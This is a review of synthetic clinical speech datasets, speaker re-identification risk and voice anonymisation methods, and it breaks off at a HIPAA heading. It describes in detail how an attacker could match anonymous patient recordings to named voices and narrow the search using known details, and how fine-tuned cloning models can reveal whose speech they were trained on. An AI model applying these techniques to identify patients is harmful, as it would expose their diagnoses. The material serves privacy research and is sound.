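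*SIMAX* provides 3,388 dialogues for testing programs that rate how well doctors communicate. Each dialogue has a target, such as a low, medium or high number of open-ended questions, so researchers can compare a program's ratings with a known answer. Two raters gave the audio a median score of 4.67 out of 5, although automatic measures of naturalness averaged only 3.03 and 2.61. Two medical students rated the clinical realism of 40 dialogues at a median of 3.00, which the rating guide describes as medically correct but rigid, like "a student reading a textbook". Orthopaedic dialogues, which make up 61% of the collection, scored 2.50. The average dialogue lasts five minutes, while a real appointment typically takes 15 to 20.

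The SIMAX team used the dialogues to test a rating program called MOSAIC. MOSAIC's counts of specific behaviours generally rose with the targets set for the dialogues, but its scores for broader qualities such as warmth did not clearly rise. MOSAIC may be insensitive to warmth, or the language model may have failed to write warmer dialogues when told to. The test cannot show which explanation is right, because the human raters judged sound and realism, not whether the dialogues met their targets.

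The 8,800 invented first visits used in the Beyond Transcription Challenge (BeTraC) come from a collection called Synth-DoPaCo, which Labrak, Grünert and colleagues (2026) created and describe in *Generating Synthetic Doctor-Patient Conversations for Long-form Audio Summarization*. When they simply asked a language model for first visits, they got only three different doctor-patient pairs in 2,800 dialogues. So they specified 100 doctors, 200 patients and 724 reasons for seeing a doctor.

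Labrak and colleagues cloned the voices from recordings of audiobook readers and matched them to the characters by gender. They could not also match by age, because the software they tried often guessed ages wrongly, especially for elderly voices. The conversations are also unlike spoken ones, with patients' turns averaging 56 words, compared with 12 to 14 in two sets of acted consultations. Whisper transcribes the finished audio with a word error rate of only 2% to 3%, despite the added echo and noise, and the researchers acknowledge that real clinical recordings may be harder to transcribe.

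Nine teams trained systems on this material to write a clinical note from the audio without first producing a transcript. The organisers tested the systems on 600 unseen synthetic consultations and 275 consultations performed by people. The systems ranked almost the same on both sets. The main score, which measures how well the medical concepts in a note match those in a reference note, had a correlation of at least 0.97 between the two sets. Researchers can therefore use a synthetic test to distinguish better systems from worse ones.

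Synthetic consultations are less reliable for predicting how many mistakes a system will make. The winner among the smaller systems had an unsupported-claim rate of 0.25% on synthetic consultations and 1.25% on acted ones. The third-placed team's rate rose from 0.38% to 3.89%. A few systems did slightly better on the acted consultations, so researchers can't apply a simple correction.

*The Beyond Transcription Challenge* describes this as transfer from synthetic to real data, but none of the consultations it calls real involved actual patients. In 272 of the 275, people acted out medical interviews about breathing problems in the format of a clinical exam. The recordings are clear, with few hesitations. A language model also wrote the reference notes for both the synthetic and the acted consultations, so a system that had learned to imitate that model's notes would have had an advantage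 on both.

Invented consultations are useful for training software to recognise rare drug names, comparing systems and finding obvious faults before anyone uses patient data. They can't show how a system responds to a worrying cough, a breathless answer or a pause before a patient admits something, because current speech models don't reproduce these cues well. A hospital that wants to know how often a system adds symptoms that patients never mentioned still has to test it on its own patients' consultations.

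### New sentences are not new patients

Moëll and Sand Aronsson suggest that a few participants could be the basis for a much larger dataset, and that synthetic speech in theory permits "unlimited amounts of clinical speech data". A cloning model can generate unlimited hours of speech in one patient's voice, but those hours still represent one person, with one condition at one stage. Patients differ in which sounds they distort, how quickly they tire and how their illness progresses, and extra sentences in the same voice contain little information about those differences.

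Research on accents shows that adding speakers can help a speech recogniser more than adding recordings of one speaker. Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, trained speech recognisers on real recordings and tested them on unfamiliar accents. With five hours of American English in total, going from one speaker to 15 cut the share of wrong characters from 19.8% to 15.6%. Increasing a single speaker's recordings to as much as 40 hours left the error rate on unfamiliar accents at around 20%, although it fell for American speakers. Accents are only an analogy for illness, but clones of one person's voice are unlikely to be more varied than 40 hours of real speech from one person.

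Researchers can get further by combining patients' patterns of dysarthria with healthy people's voices. *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation* did this with TORGO patients and tested the result on patients whose recordings were not used in training. For the four speakers it classes as severe, adding as much synthetic speech as real speech cut the WER by 40% to 51%, with M04's falling from 52.4% to 26.3%. This is good evidence that synthetic speech can improve speech recognition for new patients. However, synthetic speech alone was still less useful than real speech. Each pattern of dysarthria also came from a single patient in the training data, so adding healthy donors' voices does not add new forms of the disorder.

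*Zero- and One-Shot Data Augmentation for Sentence-Level Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025) also identifies the wide variation among dysarthric speakers as the main obstacle to generating useful data for people outside the training set. It proposes choosing synthetic sentences that match the text the recogniser will have to transcribe. This improves recognition without requiring the model to predict how an unknown patient speaks.

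Researchers can even generate impaired speech without patients' voices. *HASS* (2026) simulates a form of aphasia by adding typical errors to 40 sentences and generating them in 95 voices from a public speech collection. The resulting 4,773 clips include healthy versions for comparison. The simulated speech contains only the errors that the designers thought to include, so the HASS team also needed recordings of real patients to test software trained on the clips.

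Polle and colleagues had far more speakers than any of the dysarthria studies. They cloned English speakers' voices into Japanese and trained software on the clones to detect depression in real Japanese speech. The clones became more useful than the original English recordings at about 1,000 speakers, and results kept improving with more speakers before levelling off. Each speaker was a real person who had made recordings and filled in mental health questionnaires. With 10,000 speakers, the best clones achieved an AUC of 0.626, compared with 0.593 for the English originals. Training on about 4,000 real Japanese speakers gave 0.654, but the researchers tested that system differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

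## Can a patient be identified from shared or cloned speech?

Software can sometimes identify a patient from an unaltered recording or a good clone of their voice. The risk depends mainly on how many people an attacker has to search through and what the attacker already knows about the patient. Converting the recording to another voice makes identification harder, but researchers have traced converted speech back to the original speaker.

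### Matching voices to names

Re-identification means linking an unnamed recording to the person who spoke. An attacker would start with a set of unnamed clinical recordings and a set of recordings of named people, perhaps from YouTube. Speaker verification software would score how similar each patient's voice is to each named person's voice. The attacker would treat any pair that scores above a chosen threshold as a match.

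In *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets*, Wiepert, Malin and colleagues (2024) simulated this attack at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. They ran separate experiments on recordings of celebrities and recordings of patients because no suitable dataset contained both clinical and everyday recordings of the same people.

The researchers used YouTube interviews with more than 7,000 celebrities to test how the number of speakers affects identification. The simulated attacker had recordings of 1,000 to 7,205 named speakers and one recording from each of 150 to 1,000 unnamed speakers. The researchers put only five people in both groups, because an attacker's collection would probably include few of the patients. They set a strict threshold for a match and repeated each test with 50 random selections of speakers.

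The software found about two of the five people regardless of the size of the search, but it made more false matches as the search grew. With 1,000 named voices and 163 unnamed ones, it made 0.02 false matches for every correct one, so nearly every match was right. At 3 million comparisons, it made about one false match for every correct one, and at 6 million it made 1.41, so more than half of the matches were wrong.

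Nearly all the false matches came from unnamed people who were not in the named collection. When every unnamed person was in it, the software made only 8 false matches for every 1,000 correct ones at 6 million comparisons.

The experiment on patients tested the effect of the speech task. People having their speech assessed may repeat sentences, hold a vowel or say a syllable over and over as fast as they can. Wiepert and colleagues compared 500 named patients with 55 unnamed ones, again with five in both groups. When everyone repeated sentences, the software made 0.54 false matches per correct match. For other tasks, the ratio depended on what the named people were saying:

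| Task in the unnamed recording | False matches per correct match, named people repeating sentences | False matches per correct match, named people doing the same task |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a vowel ("aaah") | 98.5 | 0.39 |
| Repeating one syllable quickly | 8 | 1.17 |
| Repeating "puh-tuh-kuh" | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Repeating single words | 0.72 | 2.02 |

A held vowel is hard to match to ordinary speech but easy to match to another held vowel. Sharing it is safer than sharing ordinary speech only while attackers have no similar recordings to compare it with. Muller and colleagues point out that researchers can already obtain a collection of held vowels from people with ALS.

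The software did worse on patients than on celebrities, even though the patient experiment involved only 27,500 comparisons. The researchers also used a less strict threshold for patients, so the result doesn't show that patients are harder to recognise. Tayebi Arasteh, Weise and colleagues (2023), whom Muller and colleagues cite, found speakers with dysarthria about as recognisable as healthy speakers.

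### Why the size of the search matters

Suppose an attacker compares 10,000 named voices with the voices of 100 patients, making 1,000,000 comparisons. If the software wrongly matches 0.01% of pairs, the attacker gets about 100 false matches. If five of the patients are among the named voices and the software finds all five, only 5 of about 105 matches are correct. The attacker can't rely on the highest scores to find them, because in the Mayo experiment some false matches scored higher than correct ones.

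Knowing something about the patients shrinks the search. The table below keeps the false-match rate at 0.01% and assumes that the five patients remain in the search, except in the last row, where the attacker is looking for one person:

| What the attacker knows | Comparisons | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 | 100 | 5% |
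| The hospital, leaving 500 named people from the area | 500 × 100 = 50,000 | 5 | 50% |
| The hospital and each patient's age and sex, leaving about 50 people per patient | 50 × 100 = 5,000 | 0.5 | 91% |
| The diagnosis, leaving 20 named members of an online patient group | 20 × 100 = 2,000 | 0.2 | 96% |
| The name of someone who took part | 1 × 100 = 100 | 0.01 | 99% |

These figures are only illustrative. People of the same age, sex and region probably sound more alike, so the false-match rate would rise as the search narrows. But an attacker willing to miss some targets can get a false-match rate well below 0.01%. With their strict threshold, Wiepert and colleagues got about one false match per 2.4 million comparisons, although they missed three of the five people they sought. At that rate, a million comparisons would produce about 0.4 false matches.

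They conclude that the practical risk from the voice alone appears small when an attacker has to search through enough speakers. That conclusion is reasonable if the attacker knows nothing else about the patient, but patients often tell others that they have joined a study, and some post videos about their illness under their own names.

Muller and colleagues reran the Mayo method on three people who were each the only participant in a dataset. When the search covered very few speakers, almost every match was correct. When it covered about 2,300, the share of correct matches fell to between 2% and 14% for two people but was still 82% for the third. Because only one person's matches stayed mostly correct, the researchers could not tell whether the voice or the recording equipment was responsible.

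A lone participant may be identifiable even without a recognisable voice. Anyone with access to the hospital's patient list could identify the person by combining the country, condition, hospital, study protocol and date of the data agreement. Muller and colleagues therefore published only the language and type of condition for these participants.

### A good clone is a poor disguise

A clone that closely resembles a patient's voice cannot be anonymous. *SynVox2* (2023), which describes a synthetic version of a large speech collection, counts a speaker's privacy as protected only if it is hard to tell that a real and a synthetic recording come from the same person.

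Developers use similarity scores to show how good their clones are, but the same scores indicate how easily software could recognise the speaker. This applies to dysarthric speech too. Singh and colleagues found that most speakers' clones clustered near the clip they came from.

Withholding the original clip does not hide the speaker, even though the clone says new words, because an attacker can compare the clone with named recordings. A clone that sounds healthier than the patient might be easier to match to a video from before the illness, but none of these studies tested that.

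There is little direct evidence on whether an attacker could identify a patient from cloned speech. The cloning studies compare a clone with the person whose voice was cloned or a few other speakers, whereas an attacker would have to find the patient among thousands of named people. The results for real recordings are the best available guide, but they do not measure the risk from clones.

Releasing a cloning model instead of audio can also expose patients if researchers fine-tuned the model on the patients' recordings. In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three cloning models on recordings of British and other English speakers. They then tried to work out whose speech each model had learned from, using only the audio it generated and three clips of each candidate speaker.

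The AUC for distinguishing people in the training data from people outside it ranged from 0.84 to nearly 1, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one recording can influence a model, cut the AUC for one model to between 0.52 and 0.54, but it usually makes the generated speech worse.

Cai and colleagues did not test models fine-tuned on patients, but one of the three models they tested, CosyVoice 2, is the one the CoSTA team fine-tuned on speech from people with and without Alzheimer's disease. If a laboratory fine-tuned a model only on speech from people with Alzheimer's, showing that someone's voice was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

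### What conversion leaves behind

Voice conversion replaces the patient's voice, but ordinary speaker verification is a poor test of whether any trace of it remains. In *Who is Speaking Actually?* (2023), a standard verifier linked only 1.84% of 10,000 converted clips to the original speaker, little better than chance among 100 speakers. The paper concluded that the conversion method it tested did not leak the speaker's identity.

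In *Expose Your Disguise*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained software to identify the original speaker from speech that had been converted to another voice, using seven conversion methods. When they tested it on 40 people whose voices were not in the training data, it picked the right person 91% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. With 100 people and four of the methods, it was right 82% of the time.

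Two standard verifiers scored no higher than 23% on any of the seven methods in the 40-person test, but a low score from such a verifier doesn't prove that a converted recording is anonymous. Training the specialised software took 80 hours on four graphics cards, which a small laboratory could manage. The test did make the task easier by always including the right person among the candidates.

After voice conversion, the patient's words and timing remain as clues to their identity. Wellington, Liu and Yamagishi (2025), in *Quantifying Source Speaker Leakage in One-to-One Voice Conversion*, found that converted speech could also retain information about the speaker's sex, age, accent and recording environment. They tested one conversion system, and some of their groups contained only two to four people, so their results can't show which clue is most revealing.

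An attacker is more likely to identify a speaker if they can group several recordings from that person. Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, disguised recordings of 4,949 people using two systems built on voice conversion, then searched for each person among as many as 22,024 named speakers. Most speakers were rarely found when the attacker had one recording of each person, but with five recordings each, most were found on every attempt.

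This weakens the protection that a large search gives in the Mayo experiment. Clinical datasets often label all of a participant's recordings with one code, so an attacker would know which ones belong together. But Dufour and colleagues deliberately tested a worst case, in which everyone they looked for was in the named collection and they had trained their software on speech disguised by the same system.

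One study found that researchers can't easily tell in advance which participants are most vulnerable to being identified. Across 18 combinations of voice disguise, attack software and amount of speech, only five people were among the easiest to identify in all 18, while 87% were among the easiest in at least one.

Other conversions have hidden speakers' identities better in small tests. *A 1000-hour EEG-EMG-audio dataset of Japanese speech production* (2026) describes recordings converted to a voice that belongs to no real person. An attacker's equal error rate was 14% on the original speech and 52%, no better than guessing, on the converted speech. The attacker knew the conversion method, but the dataset appears to have only three participants.

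### Volunteers and designed voices

If a consultation is invented, a listener who recognises the voice learns only which volunteer or actor the researchers cloned, though a listener who knows that person may think the symptoms are real. Voice conversion can also expose donors, because traces of the donor's voice may remain in the converted speech. Wellington and colleagues give the example of a speaking device that generates speech in a healthy donor's voice and then converts it to the patient's.

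A model that generates designed voices might reproduce someone from its training data. The few direct tests are fairly reassuring. In *Creating New Voices using Normalizing Flows* (2023), listeners judged 120 generated voices to be less like the closest training voice than that voice was like its own nearest neighbour. *PromptSpeaker* (2023) generated voices from 20 written descriptions, and distances between speaker embeddings suggested that these voices probably did not belong to people in the training data.

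Both tests are small and predate the current models. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (2026) cites evidence that models copy speakers from their training data more faithfully than they copy other speakers. This suggests that the models retain something about the people they were trained on, but not that a designed voice will reproduce one of them by accident.

Research on synthetic faces is a reason to keep checking whether synthetic voices copy real speakers. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) reports examples of leaked training data in all six face datasets it examined. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026) found that one real identity dominated fewer than 5% of the synthetic samples in most datasets. Voices may differ, but even a low rate of copying could expose some people in a large collection.

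### What a match reveals

If everyone in a dataset has the same disease, identifying a participant reveals their diagnosis, even if the recording contains only a neutral sentence. Anyone who recognises one of TORGO's eight dysarthric speakers learns that the person has cerebral palsy or ALS. Other datasets label each speaker with a diagnosis. Muller and colleagues count 420 people labelled with Parkinson's disease and 311 with ALS in the Speech Accessibility Project.

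Removing diagnosis labels does not hide the patients' diagnosis if the dataset's title or description names the disease. A clone of a patient's voice also reveals the diagnosis when researchers publish it as an example of ALS speech, as does a converted recording if someone traces it to the patient.

Matching a recording to a name can also reveal much more than the diagnosis. *Listener effort measures clinically meaningful change of dysarthria in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* describes a research portal that holds speech recordings alongside participants' general health information, ALS history and measures of how well they function. The portal uses codes instead of names, and researchers have to request access. Someone who matched one recording to a name could connect that person to the rest of the record.

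False matches can also cause harm. In the example with 10,000 named voices, the attacker could wrongly match a named person to a patient about 100 times. Anyone who believed those matches would attribute a disease to people who may not have it and never took part in the study.

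## Can the voice be disguised while the illness stays audible?

A voice can be disguised while the illness stays audible, but only for some illnesses and against some attackers. Speaker anonymisation alters a recording so that nobody can recognise the speaker while the content stays usable. In clinical speech, that content includes signs of illness, which survive only if they are in a part of the recording that the disguise doesn't change. Depression often shows in what people say, so its signs can survive when another voice reads out their words. Hoarseness is in the sound of the voice, which also identifies the speaker, so disguising the voice may remove it.

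### What each method removes

Cui and colleagues tested five disguise methods on 14 clinical tasks, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease from a picture description. The equal error rates (EERs) below come from a standard verifier that compared each person's original recordings with the disguised ones.

| Method | What the software does | What is left of the original | EER across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
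| Pitch shift | Moves men's voices up and women's down by three semitones | Timing, articulation, most of the melody | 31–59% |
| Formant scaling | Stretches the frequency spectrum by a factor of 1.1 | Nearly everything else | 12–42% |
| Formant shifting | Moves each resonance by a formula | Nearly everything else | 14–40% |
| Neural voice conversion | Regenerates the speech in another person's voice | Words and timing | 43–51% |
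| Resynthesis | Transcribes the speech and has a cloning model read the text in another voice | Words | 34–54% |

Formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth, distinguish one vowel from another and also depend on the size and shape of the speaker's vocal tract. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), a report on a contest for anonymisation software, gives the formula for shifting them. The software cuts the speech into short frames, estimates the resonances in each, writes every resonance as an angle φ between 0 and π, and replaces φ with φ^α.

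Cui and colleagues set α to 0.8. In audio with 16,000 samples per second, a resonance at 500 hertz has an angle of about 0.196 radians. Raising that to the power 0.8 gives 0.272, which corresponds to about 690 hertz. A resonance at 4,000 hertz drops to about 3,650. The software then recombines the shifted resonances with the unchanged rest of the signal, which carries much of the sound of the vocal cords. This is probably why a hoarse voice still sounds hoarse afterwards.

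Neural voice conversion changes the speech much more. It keeps the timing but largely replaces the intonation, and the correlation between the old and new pitch curves was below 0.5 on every task. After resynthesis, the correlation was close to zero on most tasks, because the cloning model generates new rhythm and intonation from the text alone.

### Where the illness is in the recording

For each task, Cui and colleagues trained software to recognise the illness, once on the original speech and once on each disguised version. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for ill and healthy people, so guessing gives 50% in all the tasks below.

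| Task | Original | Formant shifting | Voice conversion | Resynthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocal cord nerve palsy, one set sentence | 90.1% | 89.4% | 83.0% | 47.3% |
| Laryngitis, one set sentence | 80.7% | 77.1% | 73.9% | 48.9% |
| Parkinson's disease, several speech tasks | 86.2% | 85.0% | 84.3% | 51.5% |
| Depression, reading a fable | 69.9% | 67.5% | 72.4% | 51.6% |
| Depression, interview | 85.3% | 80.0% | 77.4% | 89.6% |
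| Alzheimer's disease, describing a picture | 75.7% | 71.1% | 81.1% | 75.4% |

Resynthesis reduced the detection of voice disorders to guessing because it kept only the words, and everyone in the German voice-disorder recordings says the same ones: "Guten Morgen, wie geht es Ihnen?" The software produces identical transcripts for a patient with a paralysed vocal cord and a healthy person, and the cloning model then reads both in voices unrelated to either speaker's.

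In an interview, by contrast, people with depression choose their own words, and when describing a picture, people with Alzheimer's disease may struggle to name what they see. The transcript keeps those word choices and difficulties. Both depression tasks come from the same Italian collection, but resynthesis destroyed the signal only when everyone read the same fable, so whether the signal survives depends on the speaking task as well as the disease.

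The software probably wasn't detecting sadness in the resynthesised interviews. In the VoicePrivacy contest, a resynthesis system cut an emotion recogniser's accuracy from 71% to 31%, and the recogniser almost never identified sadness. Guessing among the four emotions would give 25%. Researchers can't use such recordings to study how depression changes the voice, even if a classifier still scores well on them.

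One clinical expert noticed the same loss when comparing 350 original and disguised recordings of adolescents, some of them at risk of suicide. The expert rated how well the disguise preserved the relevant information, giving 4.78 out of 5 for the content of the speech and 3.56 for its sound.

### Letting software choose the method

No method suits every task, so Cui and colleagues built CASA, a program that uses a language model to choose how to disguise a voice. A researcher describes the task and the requirements. CASA then applies a method, measures the result and tries again if the result falls short, up to seven times. It also keeps notes from earlier tasks, which reduced the average number of attempts from 2.27 to 1.56.

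A disguise counts as a success if it meets three criteria:

- The EER is at least 20%.
- Where the recordings contain names or other identifying details, the software finds them with an F1 score of at least 0.75. F1 combines the share of such details that the software finds with the share of its finds that are correct.
- Balanced accuracy in recognising the illness falls by less than three percentage points.

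CASA succeeded on all 14 tasks, while the best single method succeeded on eight. SecureSpeech, an existing system that resynthesises speech and rewrites identifying details, succeeded on four.

The comparison favours CASA, because it receives its score and can try again, while each fixed method gets one attempt. In the paper's detailed results, every task has at least one method that meets the EER and accuracy criteria at its default settings. Running all five methods and keeping the best for each task would therefore also have reached 14, apart from the masking of names that two of the tasks require. This makes the headline result weaker evidence for the language model's contribution than it seems, but it is still useful for a hospital to try several methods on its own recordings before choosing one.

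The three-point limit for accuracy is also smaller than the variation between repeated runs on the same task, which was often five to ten percentage points. Some methods must therefore have passed or failed by chance.

The threshold for names is lenient, because an F1 score of 0.75 means that the software misses a quarter of the identifying details if its misses and false alarms are about equal. CASA scored 0.86 on calls to a psychological hotline and 0.91 on cleft-palate assessments, but 0.86 could still mean about one missed detail in seven. Cui and colleagues recommend human review where any remaining leak would be unacceptable.

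The team has already used CASA to disguise the recordings of 1,223 adolescents from the suicide-risk study and share them with the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where some of the paper's authors work.

### Is an error rate of 20% enough?

At an EER of 20%, an attacker could narrow a list of 500 possible patients to about 100, and the right one would still be on it 80% of the time. This protects the patient much better than unaltered speech does, but the protection is still weak. The VoicePrivacy contest ranks systems at four levels of privacy, with minimum EERs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, so CASA's requirement is the second lowest.

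Which method does best depends on the threshold. By elimination from the detailed results, the fixed method that passed eight tasks was formant scaling, which disguises voices least overall. Its EER was between 20% and 30% on seven of those tasks, so it would have passed only one with a threshold of 30%.

A threshold of 40% would still leave a suitable method for 12 of the 14 tasks. The exceptions are vocal cord nerve palsy and cleft palate, where every method that hid the speaker well also hid too much of the disorder. For laryngitis and strained voices, only the pitch shift passes at 40%. Those two passes are doubtful, because an attacker who knows that the software moved the pitch by three semitones should be able to move it back.

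All these EERs come from a verifier that was not adapted to the disguise. Cui and colleagues also trained an attacker on disguised speech, and its average EER across the 14 tasks was 33.8%. This is encouraging, but the attacker was limited in two ways. It was trained only on resynthesised speech, although CASA chose other methods for some tasks, including formant shifting for cleft palate. It also compared disguised recordings with unaltered ones, whereas the attacker in the VoicePrivacy contest first applies the same disguise to the known person's recordings so that the two sides are alike.

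Franzreb, Teixeira and colleagues (2026) gave their attacker both advantages in *Evaluating Parkinson's Disease Detection in Anonymized Speech*. They used voice conversion and resynthesis to disguise two collections of Spanish speech from people with and without Parkinson's disease, and trained a separate attacker for each. The detection scores below are F1 scores out of 100, and the EERs are for the people with Parkinson's.

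| Recordings | Detection: original | Detection: conversion | Detection: resynthesis | EER: conversion | EER: resynthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian, sentences | 79 | 76 | 53 | 21% | 38% |
| Colombian, free speech | 80 | 74 | 49 | 10% | 30% |
| Castilian, sentences | 86 | 82 | 64 | 25% | 59% |
| Castilian, free speech | 85 | 78 | 59 | 17% | 51% |

Voice conversion preserved most signs of illness but gave only modest privacy, while resynthesis gave strong privacy but lost most of those signs. The Castilian recordings come from NeuroVoz, a collection that Cui and colleagues also used. In their study, voice conversion had an equal error rate of 48% against the standard verifier, compared with 17% to 25% against the trained attacker here. The two teams used different conversion software, so the difference in attackers may not explain the whole gap.

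In the Parkinson's study, the software replaced each short slice of the patient's speech with similar slices from a healthy speaker. Pause lengths survived almost intact and average pitch moderately well, but the tremor, pitch breaks and breathiness mostly disappeared. Timing was enough for a detector trained on converted speech. A detector trained on ordinary recordings did much worse on converted ones, scoring between 54 and 70, so a hospital can't simply run disguised speech through its existing software.

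Attackers also improve. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) invited teams to break seven anonymisation systems, and the best attacks cut the equal error rate (EER) by 25% to 44% relative to the contest's standard attack. Four of the systems had an EER of at least 40% before the stronger attacks brought them down to the 20% level. A similar relative cut would lower an EER of 20% to between 11% and 15%.

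### Average scores hide individual risk

Two disguises with similar EERs can differ in how well they protect patients' identities. Seo, Aulov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-identification Systems*, tested five systems at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, using telephone speech from 223 people. Two of the systems had EERs of roughly 35%. When the researchers searched for the original speaker, the correct person came first 12.3% of the time with one of these systems and 3.0% with the other, compared with 0.5% by chance. The correct person was in the top 50 for 45% of searches with the first system and 25% with the second.

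The reason is that the EER is an average, which can stay the same while a few people become easy to find. Dufour and colleagues found that the risk was uneven among nearly 5,000 speakers. They scored each person by how often an attacker picked them out of a crowd, from 0 for never to 1 for every attempt. Many people scored 0 and many others scored 1, so an average of 0.5 would describe hardly anyone in such a group.

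The people who were safe also varied between the study's 18 set-ups. Only 166 speakers were among the hardest to find in all of them, although 92% were among the hardest in at least one. Changing the disguise or the number of recordings affected who was exposed more than changing the attack software did. A laboratory therefore needs to test everyone again if it switches to new anonymisation software or releases more recordings per patient.

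Stronger disguises also make a collection less useful and less varied. Zhang, Lu and Yamagishi (2026), in *VoxTubeS*, made seven disguised versions of 1.29 million clips from English-language YouTube videos of 1,511 people. They measured the EER, then gave an attacker 30 disguised clips from each person and a choice of 1,000 names. To measure usefulness, they trained a new speaker verifier on each version and tested it on real speech, where a lower error rate means the version is more useful.

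| Version | EER | Correct name found | Error rate of a verifier trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 1.5% | 100% | 4.8% |
| Voice conversion (SALT-k4) | 26.8% | 17.5% | 8.9% |
| Altered speaker embedding (OHNN-BigVGAN-SC) | 38.0% | 2.5% | 12.4% |
| Resynthesis steered mildly away from the speaker (DAIEN-NCFG −0.5) | 33.4% | 14.3% | 14.1% |
| Resynthesis steered strongly away (DAIEN-NCFG −1.0) | 44.3% | 1.0% | 44.7% |

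Guessing would find the correct name 0.1% of the time, and the attacker did ten times better even against the strongest disguise. That disguise also made the collection almost useless for training a verifier. The voices had become so alike that 1,504 of the 1,511 speakers ended up in a region occupied mostly by men in the original recordings. None of this was clinical speech, and a verifier depends more on differences between speakers than a Parkinson's detector does. But losing those differences would also be a problem for researchers who want to know how an illness sounds in women or in older people.

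### A mathematical guarantee for the voice

Every result so far depends on which attacker the researchers tried. Differential privacy offers a limit that holds for any attacker. Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?*, applied a version in which each recording receives its protection before anyone shares it. A randomised procedure A has this property if, for any two possible inputs x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

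Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(x′) ∈ S]

Here x and x′ can be recordings of two different people. The formula means that no output is more than e^ε times as likely for one person as for the other. Hearing the output can therefore change an attacker's odds on which of the two was speaking by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, since the factor is about 2.7 when ε = 1 and about 55 when ε = 4.

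The procedure replaces the patient's voice with a donor's. The software computes the speaker embedding of the original recording and compares it with the embeddings of 527 donors, using cosine similarity, s. It then picks a donor at random, with probability proportional to

exp(εs / 4)

so donors who sound more like the speaker have a better chance. Finally, Qwen3-TTS reads a transcript of the recording using only the donor's embedding.

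The 4 comes from the worst case. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so swapping one speaker for another can change a donor's score by at most 2. That can change the donor's weight by a factor of up to exp(2ε/4). The software divides this weight by the total weight of all the donors, which can change by up to the same factor. The two factors multiply to at most exp(4ε/4), or e^ε, which is the limit in the definition.

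Suppose one donor has a similarity of 0.6 to the patient and another has 0.1. At ε = 4, the first donor is exp(4 × 0.5 / 4) = exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as the second, so the choice reveals little about the patient. At ε = 40, the ratio is exp(5) ≈ 148, so the chosen donor is a strong hint of what the patient sounds like.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the patient's own embedding, which worked much worse. Qwen3-TTS's embedding has 2,048 numbers, and the noise has to be large enough to hide the greatest possible difference between any two speakers. At ε = 1, the noise would typically be about 4,000 times as long as the longest embedding the researchers allowed. Some of the noise also doesn't help disguise the voice, because it changes the embedding's length, which verifiers ignore when they compare directions.

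Adding that much noise produces an embedding unlike any voice the model has learned, and the model often generates generic speech that runs on until it reaches its maximum length. With less noise, at an ε of around 2,500, the average EER was close to what guessing would give, but an attacker who accepted only 1% of false matches could recognise 20% to 30% of the true ones. If a donor's embedding is used instead, the model can generate normal speech because the embedding always describes a real voice.

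With donor selection, attackers did no better than chance up to an ε of about 100. Above that, when the software picked a new donor for every recording, the donors came increasingly from the same few people who resembled the speaker, and the EER fell to about 26% in the hardest test. When the software kept one donor per speaker, the EER stayed near 50% throughout. The speech remained clear, with a word error rate below 8%.

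The good results at high values of ε come from tests, and the mathematical guarantee adds almost no assurance. At ε = 100, the formula allows one person to be e^100 times (a number with 44 digits) as likely as another to produce a given output. A high ε does make the donor resemble the speaker more. In a separate test with 100,000 artificial donors, the average similarity between speaker and donor was 0.004 when the choice was purely random, 0.216 at ε = 10 and 0.665 at ε = 50. Clinical researchers who don't need the resemblance could choose donors at random, so that the choice reveals nothing about the patient's voice.

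The guarantee does not cover the words, so a name, a diagnosis or a characteristic turn of phrase passes from the transcript into the new recording. The attackers in the tests also used ordinary verifiers that had not been trained on disguised speech. *Listen to the Features* (2026) describes the rules of the 2026 VoicePrivacy contest, which give attackers the anonymisation software and let them train on its output. Tsaprazlis and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker might do better than theirs, although the formal limit on what the voice reveals would still hold.

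The paper includes no tests on clinical recordings, so the method's effect on patients' speech is an inference. The guarantee holds because the original sound affects the output only through the choice of donor. That requires resynthesis from text, and in the CASA study the same kind of process reduced the detection of voice disorders to chance. The method therefore looks suitable for interviews in which the illness shows in the words, but not for studying hoarseness, tremor or dysarthria. With severely dysarthric speakers it could get even the words wrong, because the transcript would contain so many mistakes. Voice conversion would preserve more signs of illness, but only by keeping some of the original sound, which the guarantee does not cover.

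A second inference is that the question of consent passes from the patient to the donor, because the method protects the patient's voice by publishing someone else's. The study's 527 donors are real people from a public speech collection, and the guarantee does not extend to them. Tsaprazlis and colleagues suggest filling the pool with synthetic voices where the donors' licence does not cover this use, and the mathematics works equally well with those.

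## Does privacy law still apply once speech is synthetic?

Privacy law still applies to synthetic speech if someone could link it to a real patient or speaker. It usually also applies to the recordings used to make the speech, even if the speech itself can't be linked to anyone. Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR has an exemption for synthetic data.

Research papers often oversimplify this question. *When Multiple Scripts Matter* makes a case for synthetic speech that holds up under HIPAA, mainly because of its scripts. The 316 dialogues are Korean translations of text from three public collections, at least one of which consists of mock consultations, and no patient's voice was used to make the audio. The same argument doesn't apply to the recordings that Moëll and Sand Aronsson converted, because patients spoke all of them.

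### Which recordings HIPAA covers

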